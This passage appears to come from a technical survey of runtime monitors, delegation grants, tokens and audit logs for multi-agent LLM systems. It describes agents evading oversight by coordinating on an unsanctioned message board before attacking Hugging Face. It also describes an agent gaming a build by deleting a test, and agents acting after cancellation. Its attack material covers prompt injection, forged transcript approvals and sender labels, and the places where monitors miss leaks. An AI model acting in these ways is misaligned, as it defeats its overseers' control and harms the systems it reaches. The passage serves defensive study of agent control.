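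*SafePar* solves the ordering problem by recording where parallel work begins and ends. A fork event states how many branches start, and a join event marks the point at which all of them have finished. The example becomes

⟨T  fork₂ ( ⟨D₁ D₁⟩ , ⟨D₂ D₂⟩ ) join  T⟩

Events are ordered within each branch but not across branches, so two logs that differ only in how they interleave D₁'s and D₂'s events describe the same run.

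The automaton that reads these runs extends the visibly pushdown automaton with fork and join transitions. At a fork, it saves its current state on the outer stack and starts one run per branch, each with an empty stack. Within a branch, calls push and returns pop as before. When every branch has finished, the join transition determines the next state based on the saved state and how many branches ended in each state, but not which ones.

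### The two-approvals policy

*SafePar* illustrates this with a console for deleting production databases. The console must log each request and then ask several reviewers in parallel, and at least two of them must approve. The policy is

⟨delete  ⟨log log⟩  ∥( ⟨review ⟨approve approve⟩ review⟩ ≥ 2 )  delete⟩

where ∥ introduces a condition on parallel branches. Suppose the console asks three reviewers and the third does not approve. The automaton first reads the calls to delete and log. At the fork it starts three runs.

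| Branch | Events | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨review ⟨approve approve⟩ review⟩ | approved |
| 2 | ⟨review ⟨approve approve⟩ review⟩ | approved |
| 3 | ⟨review review⟩ | not approved |

At the join, two branches are in the *approved* state, so the condition holds and the automaton then accepts the return from delete. With only one approval, it would reject the run.

In an agent system, O could ask three reviewer agents about a release under the same policy, with the harness running the automaton. The harness would have to record each approval as an event, because a sentence in a reviewer's report could come from planted text. The policy also counts branches without examining the arguments of calls, so it cannot detect whether two approvals came from different reviewers or whether the reviewers saw the same version.

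Another restriction is that when a policy sets several conditions on branches, the first event of each branch must show which condition applies to it. If every sub-agent began with the same "start" event, a policy could not set one condition for testers and another for reviewers, so the start event should include the type of agent.

Permission checks also need an addition, because each branch starts with an empty stack, without the grants of O and T. At the fork, the harness can compute the permissions that all the callers share and give each branch a copy. It can discard the copies at the join.

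#### Measured delay

*SafePar* tests twelve policies on a hospital application and four of them on a hotel application, with 200 concurrent requests. Monitoring added 0.142 to 1.26 milliseconds per request. For the policies labelled as quorum rules, which resemble the two-approvals policy, it added 0.35 to 0.56 milliseconds. The automata had at most 26 states, so five bits were enough to pass the current state from one service to the next.

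In synthetic applications with about 100 calls, monitoring added less than 10 milliseconds of delay. The average was 0.035 milliseconds per call when calls ran in parallel and 0.078 when they ran in sequence, because parallel branches do their monitoring at the same time. A policy describing an agent that plans first and then checks each action for safety before running it added 0.73 milliseconds, but the test used ordinary web services and no language model.

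Like SafeTree, the prototype reports violations only after a run has finished. *SafePar* proposes blocking a request as soon as no continuation could satisfy the policy. To use this, a developer should make the dangerous step a separate call after the join, so that the harness can block it.

The method covers only parallel work in which the parent waits for every branch. It does not cover callbacks, message queues or other looser arrangements, or background sub-agents that keep running while the parent does something else.

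### Sub-agents that outlive their caller

An orphaned instance is one that is still running after its parent has returned, crashed or been stopped. In the monitor's calculation, an orphan can gain a permission that nobody granted. Suppose D starts a long download and T returns without waiting. Before T returned, the permissions shared by O, T and D were {read}. If the monitor removes T's frame, O is D's only remaining caller, and D gains the fetch permission because O and D share {read, fetch}.

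The monitor can prevent this by storing the shared permissions in D's frame when D starts, or by keeping T's frame until all its descendants have ended. The harness also needs a rule for what happens to D when T ends. Stopping D along with T is the safest default, since T can no longer receive D's report. If the work should continue, the harness should record which open instance is now responsible for it and leave D's permissions unchanged.

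Stopping an instance is not always reliable. Li and colleagues tested the controls for background tasks in the three command-line products they had examined for inheritance, with five runs for each. In Claude Code, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the list, but the task's process kept running. The operating system had transferred it to the machine's first process, which takes over processes whose parent has exited. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly by sending an interrupt to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI listed background processes but had no tool to stop them.

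A task's identifier can refer to a wrapper, a small program that launches the program that does the work. Ending the wrapper does not necessarily end the program it launched. Li and colleagues recommend identifiers that cover a process and all its descendants.

If a monitor treated Claude Code's success message as a return event, it would remove the frame of a process that was still running, and the rule that every instance must return would appear satisfied. It is better to record the stop request and the confirmed end as separate events, and to take the confirmation from the operating system's process records. The distinction also matters for revocation, because a surviving process may still hold the credentials it started with.

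### Sessions that resume later

Agents can also stop and continue hours or days later. The harness saves a transcript, the record of messages and tool results, and loads it when the user resumes the session. According to Li and colleagues, all three products restored the session's content but not its permission mode. If a monitor saved a frame in bypass mode and reopened it unchanged, it would show looser permissions than the resumed agent has.

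The transcript is also a poor source of evidence about earlier approvals. Li and colleagues added a forged record in the transcript's own format, and all three products loaded it as a user message in all eight runs per product. Records in the wrong format had no effect. A resumed model may therefore see an approval the user never gave, so the harness should look up permissions in a record that the agent cannot edit. Li and colleagues used harmless text, so they did not test whether a model would act on a false approval.

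A resumed agent is best treated as a new instance with a pointer to the old one. The monitor records a return when the session is saved, and a new start with a new grant of privileges when the session resumes. If the monitor kept the old frame open, every later return would either have to wait for that frame to close or break the nesting.

Scheduled work needs the same treatment because a task may start long after the user's original request has finished. The start record should name the person who authorized the schedule. In Claude Code, a scheduled task survived when a session was saved and resumed, although it did not run in the non-interactive mode that Li and colleagues used.

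Long-running agents also need to know the time, since a grant may expire. Li and colleagues found that a false date in a note did not affect the agent's actions in any of 30 runs, because the agent checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. The harness should therefore check expiry dates itself.

### Messages between agents

Some systems let agents write to each other directly. A message from D to O that bypasses T is neither a call nor a return, so it leaves the stack unchanged even though it may affect O's next action. If the monitor records the message as an internal event, the record needs to include the sender and the recipient.

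A monitor should get the sender's name from the harness, which can identify the instance that produced each report, because a name in the message text may be false. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false sender label into its own report. Claude Code altered the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a data format that kept it separate from the real label. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, so the parent's model could not tell the false label from the real one. The test did not measure whether this changed the model's behaviour.

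### Monitoring without a global order of events

When agents run on several servers, there may be no reliable single order of events, because the servers' clocks differ slightly and log entries arrive late. Even a perfect log would not show what information each agent had, because one agent may have sent a message that the next had not received.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) proposes judging each decision by its causal past, meaning the events that could have influenced it. One event comes causally before another if a chain of steps and messages leads from the first to the second. Each link in the chain connects either an agent's event to that agent's next event or the sending of a message to its receipt. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they have no causal order, and the monitor does not impose one.

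In Bollig's main example, a test runner and a security agent check a code change, and a committer decides whether to merge it. An orchestrator sends the merge proposal. The committer may merge only if the latest visible results from both reviewers are favourable and concern the version in the proposal. For the test runner, the rule is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)

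The @ operator refers to the test runner's latest event in the committer's causal past, and S means "since". The tests must have passed for this version, with no failure recorded since.

To find the causal past, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter for every agent. An agent increases its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. The recipient keeps the larger value for each agent from its own list and the attached one, then increases its own counter because receiving a message is also an event. The table shows a simplified version of the example without the security agent. Its counters are in the order test runner, orchestrator, committer.

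| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Test runner records a pass | (1, 0, 0) |
| Test runner sends the result | (2, 0, 0) |
| Committer receives the result | (2, 0, 1) |
| Orchestrator sends the merge proposal | (0, 1, 0) |
| Test runner finds a failure | (3, 0, 0) |
| Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) |
| Committer decides | (2, 1, 3) |

The failure is the test runner's third event, but the first counter in the committer's clock is only 2 when the committer decides. The failure is therefore not in the decision's causal past, and the rule allows the merge. A monitor with a complete log in time order would have blocked the merge.

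Bollig does not consider it a mistake for the committer to merge before learning of a failure, since it cannot act on a result it has not received. The rule means "merge once the required checks have passed, unless a later failure is visible". A team that wants to wait for every check has to add a step in which the reviewers confirm that they have finished. The same choice arises when a user revokes a permission and the message has not yet reached a sub-agent. Causal order can show that the sub-agent did not know about the revocation, but to prevent the action, the system has to check the permission where it is used.

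Each agent can evaluate these rules from its own clock and the values it has received, without a central observer. The workflow can use the result to choose its next step, such as blocking a merge or requesting new tests, instead of reporting a violation afterwards. Bollig proves that the local evaluation always agrees with the formal definition and has checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

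The formal model assumes a fixed, finite set of agents, which suits workflows that a developer writes in advance. Coding agents create sub-agents while running, so the clock would need a new counter for each one, or 156 counters for the full tree described earlier. The method also depends on recording every message. If one agent writes text to a shared file and another reads it, the clock won't reflect the connection unless the harness treats the write and the read as a message.

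### Coordination outside the delegation tree

Such unrecorded connections can become large. In July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

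That is nearly 60 messages or files per agent. A delegation tree would record who started each of the 1,200 agents but none of these exchanges. A separate monitor for each agent could see its own agent posting and reading, but not that hundreds of others were working towards the same end.

Detection from the outside was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. Infosecurity Magazine argues that investigators need records of what each agent read before it acted, including messages from other agents. Without these records, investigators can reconstruct what the agents did but not what influenced them.

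The most useful warning sign for a monitor would be agents communicating through a channel they aren't supposed to use. The harness can keep a list of the places where agents are supposed to exchange information, such as the project repository, and raise an alarm when several instances read and write anywhere else. It can do this without understanding the messages, but it has to see the traffic, and an agent that has found a route around the harness may leave no record there. The monitor then has to get the missing events from the operating system and the network.

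Causal order would be less useful once a board has many users, because an agent that reads the whole board has every earlier contributor in its causal past. After a while, almost every action appears to depend on almost every agent. To find out who prompted the attack, an investigator would need to know which posts each agent had opened and when. For a live monitor, it is more practical to count the agents using an unlisted channel. A limit of two or three would have been exceeded long before 700 agents joined.

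## Recording and narrowing authority at each delegation

Stack inspection catches T's grant of fetch only when D tries to download something. To refuse event 3 itself, a harness needs a written grant for every agent instance and a rule for comparing a child's grant with its parent's.

### The subset test

*DelegateGuard* describes a reference monitor that works this way. Each grant has seven fields:

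- **Holder:** the instance that may use the grant.
- **Purpose:** a path such as build-repair/test. One purpose lies within another if it equals or extends that path.
- **Labels:** the kinds of data the holder may move, such as confidential contract clauses.
- **Operations:** what the holder may do.
- **Sinks:** the destinations to which the holder may send data.
- **Depth:** how many further levels of delegation may follow.
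- **Revocation mark:** whether someone has withdrawn the grant.

The monitor keeps the grants in its own table, each with an identifier that agents cannot forge and a pointer to the parent's grant. A parent can start a child only if the parent's grant is still active and has a depth above zero. The child's purpose must lie within the parent's, its labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the parent's, and its depth must be smaller than the parent's.

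The table applies this to the running example, assuming that labels and sinks cause no problem.

| Field | O | T | D, as T requests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | build-repair | build-repair/test | build-repair/test/libraries |
| Operations | read, write, test, fetch | read, test | read, fetch |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

T's operations do not include fetch, so the monitor refuses the grant and D does not start. O holds fetch, but the monitor compares each grant with the one directly above it. If it compared D's grant with O's, T could start a sub-agent to obtain any permission that O had withheld from T. D can download files only if O starts D itself or includes fetch in T's grant.

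T might also have received fetch from someone other than O. A delegate may combine the authority it received with permissions it holds independently, as Bucci notes in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. DelegateGuard derives each grant from a single parent grant, so T would need a second grant that records the other source. Bucci also warns against banning further delegation, because delegates who cannot pass on a reduced grant tend to share their full credentials instead.

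When an instance acts, the monitor checks that the instance holds the grant and that the purpose, operation, data labels and destination fall within it. The monitor also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it.

The subset test makes these later checks simpler. If every grant passed it, the sets of operations form a chain

*G*ₙ ⊆ *G*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *G*₁

and their intersection, which stack inspection would compute, is just *G*ₙ. The monitor then needs only the acting instance's own grant and the revocation marks above it. A monitor that raised an alarm at event 3 but let D start would lose this property and would still have to compute the intersection.

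The action test also refuses event 4 if the request reaches the monitor, because D's grant does not include deploy. But D could bypass the monitor by sending the credential straight to the deployment service from a shell, so *DelegateGuard* requires a network policy that stops agents from opening their own connections.

### What DelegateGuard blocks and what it cannot

The tests used five office workflows, including contract summaries, e-mail triage and code review. Planted instructions reached the agents through tool results, shared memory or messages from other agents. Each instruction told the agent to send data to an outside address, create a sub-agent with wider authority, or act after the user had cancelled the task. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked runs per model. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 runs and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every proposal.

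Both models are small, and every attack broke a rule that the monitor checks directly, so any correct implementation would block it. The result shows that these models need an outside check, but it is weak evidence about how well the monitor withstands a cleverer attack.

In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged free-form messages and could revise their plans after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. All 45 runs without an attack still completed their tasks. In one e-mail run, the model repeated its request for a forbidden transmission after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

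All nine remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. Code review made up nine of the 45 attacked runs, so every attack on that workflow succeeded. The rate of 0.20 therefore depends on how many such workflows the benchmark contains and is not a general failure rate.

*DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor cannot close the gap if it checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or amount of the data. Such a monitor allows a harmless message to a destination that the grant permits, even if an outsider can read messages there. It therefore also allows a message that contains a secret but is the same in everything the monitor checks. Ferrando's condition for exact monitoring is based on the same reasoning.

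In the running example, O may write to the repository. If the repository is public, O could copy a secret into a source file without exceeding its grant.

Inspecting content closes this gap but can block legitimate work. In another test with 26 attacks, a filter that stopped every message containing the secret prevented all leaks, but it blocked four of five legitimate tasks because they involved sending confidential data to someone entitled to it. DelegateGuard let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate task. A developer can block less legitimate work by inspecting content only at destinations that outsiders can read.

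A fixed list of allowed destinations also let only three of the 26 attacks through. In ten other cases, however, the list permitted the action and DelegateGuard blocked it. In five of these, a worker acted after the user had cancelled, and in the other five, it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination.

A trusted component outside the model derives the first grant of authority from the user's task, and the monitor cannot correct that grant if it is too wide. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still blocked the other 15, in which an agent tried to act after a cancellation.

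### Intersections, budgets and prohibited combinations

Instead of refusing a grant that is too wide, the harness can cut it down. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes this approach in a design called the Agentic Principal Chain. An instance's scope *S* consists of the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *C* it may handle, and a set *X* of prohibited combinations of actions. The harness combines two scopes as follows:

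*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A child receives its parent's scope combined with the scope defined for the child's role. Each delegation can only remove permissions or add prohibitions.

At event 3, T holds {read, test} and D's role calls for {read, fetch}, so D starts with the intersection, {read}. DelegateGuard would have refused to start D. Using the intersection lets D do part of its job, but T's attempt to pass on fetch no longer causes a visible refusal. The harness should therefore record both what T requested and what D received, so that the mismatch is visible before a download fails.

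#### Budgets that children inherit

The Agentic Principal Chain also limits how much an agent can do with its permissions. The user's session starts with six ceilings, covering delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. A child agent's ceilings cannot be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child.

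For potential damage, the operator assigns each resource *r* a number *blast*(*r*) between 0 and 1. An instance *p* can reach only the resources in

*R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : *blast*(*r*) ≤ β_max(*p*) − β_consumed(*p*)}

where β_max is the ceiling and β_consumed is the amount already used. Suppose the ceiling is 1.0, the repository has a value of 0.2 and the live servers have a value of 0.8. Once O has used 0.7, a new sub-agent can reach the repository but not the live servers, even if its scope lists both.

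Muruaga proves that this set never grows from parent to child, though a parent can pass on its scope unchanged. The theorem applies only along a single chain, so parallel sub-agents have to share one counter, as they do for a budget of instances or tokens.

#### Combinations of permitted actions

An agent that may read confidential files and send e-mail can leak the files without exceeding either permission. To prevent this, the set *X* lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session. Before each action, the harness checks it against everything the session's agents have already done. Longer ordered sequences cover attacks that avoid a listed pair, such as reading a file, copying its contents elsewhere and then sending the copy.

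If D had been allowed to download files in the running example, prohibiting the pair (fetch, write) would prevent O from repairing the build, much as history-based control does. Prohibiting the sequence (fetch, write, deploy) instead would allow the repair but stop any agent from publishing the result in the same session.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if the list covers every such outcome and the harness checks actions one at a time. An attacker can still split the steps between two sessions, because each session starts with a new history.

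### Security and utility of the Agentic Principal Chain

On InjecAgent, the list of combinations blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9 percent of those attempts through. Another 510 attacks needed only a single harmful action, and 60.4 percent of them succeeded even with the full list, because the action was within the agent's scope and involved no combination.

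For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model would have made that call itself. Without controls, between 75 and 100 percent of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the type of attack, but none succeeded with controls in place. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task required.

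The controls also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. The table gives the percentage of these tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed while attacks were present. In strict mode, the software refused every action that needed a person's approval. In interactive mode, it simulated a person who approved those actions.

| Tasks | No controls | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
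| Workspace | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Slack | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Across all 949 combinations of task and attack, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and 8.6 in interactive mode. The interactive figure is probably too low, since a real person would sometimes be absent or refuse a legitimate action.

Evidence on delegation itself is weaker. It comes from 99 scenarios in Muruaga's own test suite, with chains of two to eight delegations. Every scenario gave the expected result. These results show that the code follows its design, but they do not measure how often useful sub-agents would lack a permission they need.

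### Tokens that carry a grant between servers

A harness that runs every agent on one machine can keep all grants in a table. When sub-agents call services on other machines, they usually send the grant in a token, a piece of data that the service can verify.

OAuth is the most common system for letting one program act for a user. Its Token Exchange extension lets a program present one token and receive another for use further down the chain. The new token can contain nested actor claims, which list the parties acting for the user, so D's token could name the user and list D, T and O. This gives a monitor the caller chain, but as Muruaga points out, recording the chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. A server may issue a token with fewer permissions, but the format has no rule limiting each token to the permissions of the one before it.

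Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, build narrowing into the token. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer has a key *k* and creates a token with identifier *id*. Each added condition *c*ᵢ then produces a new code:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

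The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest code. Anyone who holds the token can add a condition by using the current code as the key for computing the next code. To remove a condition, the holder would need the previous code, which it cannot work out from the current one. A service that knows *k* recomputes the whole series of codes and then checks that every condition is met.

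Suppose O adds the condition "read or test only" to a token before giving it to T. If T then adds "read or fetch only" before passing the token to D, both conditions apply, so D can only read. This works only if T never receives O's original token, which would give T all of O's authority even if O instructed T to narrow it.

Biscuit, a newer format, also lets holders add conditions but not remove them. It uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret key used to create it.

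In their simplest form, all these tokens work for anyone who has a copy. *Delegation Without Trust* describes extensions that tie a token to its holder by requiring the holder to prove it has a particular cryptographic key.

The token should also be tied to the request. Bucci describes a system that signed the authorization and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this flaw by using a single signature to cover both.

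### A broker that issues every token

*Delegation Without Trust* combines these features in an authorization broker, a trusted service between the agents and their tools. The broker relies on workload identity, a cryptographic identity that the infrastructure gives to a running program. A delegation from T to D would work as follows:

1. T proves its workload identity and presents its own token.
2. The broker checks that the token belongs to T and that the permissions requested for D do not exceed it.
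3. The broker issues a short-lived token that only D's workload can use.
4. D presents the token with each tool call. The broker checks the signature, the holder, the conditions and any revocation, and then records the delegation chain in a log.

The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to remove a condition, use a stolen token and delegate a token that belonged to another workload. It also rejected all 200,000 randomly generated or altered tokens. Random tokens can reveal programming errors, but they were very unlikely to contain a valid code.

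The researchers then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent that held its parent's unrestricted token could reach all 8,100, while one with a token from the broker could reach 1.5 on average. The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation. This shows that the reachable set depends on the grant and not on the size of the system, but real sub-tasks may need far broader grants. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. Neither the code nor a test with a live model is available.

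One attack succeeded, as the researchers had expected. An attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use the victim's token. This matters for coding agents, because O, T and D may all run inside one harness process. If the infrastructure issues an identity to the process, all three share it, and the broker cannot tell whether T or D is presenting a token. The harness then has to keep the tokens itself and attach the right one to each call, or run each sub-agent as a separate workload.

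| Format | Records the chain | Narrows authority | Use of a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes, in nested actor claims | Only if the issuing server chooses to | Possible without an extension |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Through the added conditions | Yes, any holder can add conditions | Possible unless a condition names the holder |
| The broker's tokens | Yes, in the broker's log | Yes, at every exchange | Requires the victim's workload identity |

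### Standards for agent delegation

The individual parts are mature, but standards do not yet combine them for agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026) reports that no standard profile combines enforcement outside the model with a new token at each delegation, where each token is short-lived, tied to the receiving agent and narrower in scope than the one before. Even OAuth 2.1, the next version of the underlying protocol, was still a draft then.

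The Decentralized Identity Foundation's document is also only an editor's draft, with no ratified version listed. Bucci uses it to ask standards bodies for rules on checking authority when an agent acts, not only when it receives a credential. The draft sets out requirements but doesn't define a token format or protocol, so a developer who needs a delegation chain today has to choose the fields and narrowing rules, and two organisations may choose differently.

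### Revoking a grant during a task

Under DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. If the user cancels O's task, T and D lose their authority too. If O revokes only T's grant, D loses its authority too, but O can continue. The monitor checks the whole chain of grants at each action, so a sub-agent that was queued when the user cancelled the task cannot act when it starts.

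Revocation is harder when a service can verify tokens without contacting the issuer. A macaroon's authentication code remains valid after the issuer revokes the macaroon, so the service can't detect the revocation from the token alone. The service can check each token against a revocation list, which takes a network request, or the issuer can set short expiry times, which leaves a revoked token usable until it expires.

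Even an immediate lookup leaves a race, because D's request can pass the check just before the user's revocation arrives and the service can carry it out just afterwards. Bucci considers some race of this kind unavoidable. A harness can shorten it by checking the grant again when the action takes effect, and it can settle the order of events for actions it carries out itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, settle the order by having the harness first reserve each action and then commit it. Any policy change cancels all outstanding reservations, so an action reserved under the old policy cannot go ahead under the new one.

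Neither method interrupts a program that is already running. Stopping one requires control over the process, as with orphaned agents.

Even when no one cancels a task, its credential can remain valid and pass every check after the work is finished, which Bucci calls "ghost execution." A harness can prevent most such cases by revoking an instance's grant as soon as the instance returns.

### One approval, several executions

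A user who approves an action usually expects it to happen once. But agents retry failed steps, make new plans and resume after crashes, and each of these can repeat the action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) summarizes research by Xu and colleagues in which a single approval led to several executions even though every token worked only once, because each retry obtained a new token based on the same approval.

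Suppose the user approves one deployment of version 2.4. The server publishes it, but the connection breaks before O receives confirmation. O assumes the deployment failed and asks for another token. The new token is valid and unused, and its parameters match the approval, so a check of the token alone would allow a second deployment.

Xu and colleagues propose that the issuer keep a permanent count of how many times each approval has led to an execution. For the user's one deployment, the limit would be one, however many tokens O requested. The count has to survive crashes and rollbacks, in which the harness restores an earlier state. Shah and Kathrotia place it outside the agent's transcript because a rollback would otherwise erase the record that the action took place.

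The issuer also has to decide whether to increase the count before or after the action. If it increases the count first and the harness then crashes, the approval may be used up although nothing happened. If it acts first, a crash before the count increases may allow the action to happen twice. For deployments and payments, the first error is usually safer, because the user can approve the action again.

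A complementary method makes legitimate retries harmless. In Zhu and Wang's design, every request has an identifier. If an agent sends exactly the same request again, the harness returns the stored result without repeating the action. If the agent reuses the identifier for a different request, the harness refuses that request. This handles O's retry if O keeps the original identifier, but O might create a new identifier after a crash, so the harness still needs the count.

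Muruaga's approval tokens prevent a different abuse, in which an agent uses approval for one payment to make a larger one. They do this by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved action, its target and its parameters.

### Goals that an agent sets itself

An agent working on a long task often changes its own plan. O may decide that the build fails because of one test, set itself the goal of making the build report success, and delete the test. The user asked for a repair, but every check described so far would pass because O has write permission and no sub-agent exceeds its grant.

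Zhu and Wang require authorization for each new or changed goal. The user or a trusted service first approves a structured contract for the task. The contract lists the permitted sequences of actions, the resources, the states that must never occur, any obligations such as a review, and the condition for completion. The agent must then submit every new goal in the same structured form, and the harness checks the goal before it takes effect.

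Let *L* be the set of action sequences that the contract permits and *t* the actions taken so far. The set *t*⁻¹*L* contains every way of continuing from *t* that stays within *L*. If *K*_parent contains the continuations still open to the parent goal, the continuations of a new goal must satisfy

*K*_new ⊆ *K*_parent ∩ *t*⁻¹*L*

Completing the new goal and any remaining work must also meet the parent goal's completion condition. The new goal cannot add resources or drop an obligation. If the user's contract required the existing tests to run and pass, the harness would reject O's goal of deleting a test so that the build reports success.

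In Zhu and Wang's example, a deployment has failed. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review and direct live traffic to the selected version, but live traffic must not reach an unreviewed version. Checking only against a list of permitted actions would let the agent skip the review, because the other two actions are each permitted. If a new plan omits the review, the goal check rejects it before the agent can redirect any traffic.

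The researchers built 48 pairs of cases, each with one legitimate change of plan and one that departed from the task. With a list of permitted actions, 33 of the 48 departures reached a forbidden state. The full method stopped all 48 departures and allowed every legitimate change. A strong alternative checked the complete action history and all planned continuations. It also avoided every forbidden state but let 11 departures through. Of these, five used additional resources, five relied on an outdated authorization, and one combined sub-tasks without the required evidence.

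The tests applied rules to cases that the researchers designed, and the 48 pairs contain only 25 different structures. No language model chose the goals. The results therefore show that the checks work when a task has a complete contract, but they don't show how often real agents would propose goals that the contract's writer had not foreseen.

Parallel sub-tasks also make the check expensive, because the harness examines every order in which their actions could occur. For sub-tasks with ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ actions, the number of orders is at most

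(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! · … · ℓₘ!)

Two sub-tasks with five actions each can be interleaved in 252 orders, just under the prototype's limit of 256 for a combined goal. Three such sub-tasks give 756,756 orders, so the prototype rejects the combination.

For a coding agent, writing the contract is probably the larger obstacle. Zhu and Wang do not let free text grant authority, so someone has to turn "repair the build" into permitted actions and a completion condition before O starts. A short contract that covers only a few points, such as which tests O must keep and which servers it must not touch, would be easier to write, but it would leave O free to depart from the task in every other respect.

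## Events and fields that agent software must record

The checks described so far depend on which instance started which, what grant the new instance received, and who approved a change. The harness has access to these facts only at the time of the event. If it does not record them then, a monitor has to infer them from the transcript, where a planted line can look like a user's approval.

### Events

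The harness should write a record for each of the following events as it happens.

| Event | Why it needs its own record |
|---|---|
| Delegation requested | The harness may refuse the request or give less than the agent asked for. If it started D with {read}, only this record would show that T had asked for fetch |
| Delegation started | It gives the grant that the new instance received, and the monitor pushes a frame |
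| Delegation returned or terminated | The monitor removes the frame. A crash or a stop command can end an instance that never delivers a report |
| Action allowed or denied | A denied action changes nothing outside the harness, so no other log will show the attempt |
| Permission mode changed | One change can affect every later action in the session |
| Approval given | An approval may cover a single call or the rest of the session |
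| Credential issued or used | If D uses a credential that nobody issued to it, the monitor finds a use with no matching issue |
| Grant changed or revoked | A running agent may keep a permission for some time after the user withdraws it |
| Message sent between agents | A message can influence an agent that is neither the sender's parent nor its child |

### Fields, and what fails without them

Every record needs an event type, a time and a sequence number, because a stack depends on the order of events. The table lists the other fields and the problem caused by omitting each one.

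| Field | Contents | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | A unique name for the running instance | Two testers of the same type look like one agent, and the monitor can't tell whose grant applies |
| Parent instance | The instance that started this one | The monitor cannot rebuild the stack or find D's callers |
| Root task | The user's request at the top of the tree | An approval for one task can appear to cover another |
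| Depth | The number of levels below the first agent | The monitor loses a way to notice a missing start record |
| Grant and parent grant | An identifier for each, with the permissions listed when the grant is made | The monitor cannot test whether D's grant exceeds T's |
| Policy version | An identifier for the rules in force | After a rule change, nobody can tell whether an earlier decision was correct at the time |
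| Authority before and after | The permissions the instance held on each side of the event | A gain in authority looks like ordinary use of a permission the instance already had |
| Cause | The person, agent, rule or service behind the event | An approved gain looks like an unapproved one |
| Credential identifier | A non-secret name for the key or token | The monitor cannot match a use to an issue, and the operator may not know which key to revoke |
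| Whether the caller waits | Yes or no, on every start record | The monitor cannot choose between a new frame on the same stack and a separate branch |

The recorded depth is a useful check on the depth a monitor gets by counting parents. If D's record gives a depth of 2 and the log contains only one instance above D, a start record is missing.

The authority fields can list only permissions visible to the harness. If the deploy credential was in an environment variable that D could read, D's effective authority included deploy from the moment D started. The harness detects this only when D uses the credential, so the record gives the time of first use as the time D gained the permission. That is the latest time at which D could have obtained it.

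The policy version should identify the rules that the harness enforces, not the instructions given to the model. Many projects write security rules into an instruction file for the agent, but in a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, between 84 and 96 percent of such rules had no matching control in the harness. If a log recorded only the version of that file, a reader could wrongly assume that the harness enforced its rules.

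### Three records from the running example

These are compact records for events 2, 3 and 4. The requests that came before the two starts would have records of their own.

```
2  delegation started     10:02:11
   instance T   parent O   task r1   depth 1
   grant g2 {read, test}   parent grant g1
   authority {} -> {read, test}
   cause: request by O     policy p7   caller waits: yes

3  delegation started     10:03:40
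   instance D   parent T   task r1   depth 2
   grant g3 {read, fetch}  parent grant g2
   authority {} -> {read, fetch}
   cause: request by T     policy p7   caller waits: yes

4  credential used        10:05:02
   instance D   parent T   task r1   depth 2
   grant g3                parent grant g2
   authority {read, fetch} -> {read, fetch, deploy}
   cause: none recorded    policy p7   credential: deploy-key-3
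```

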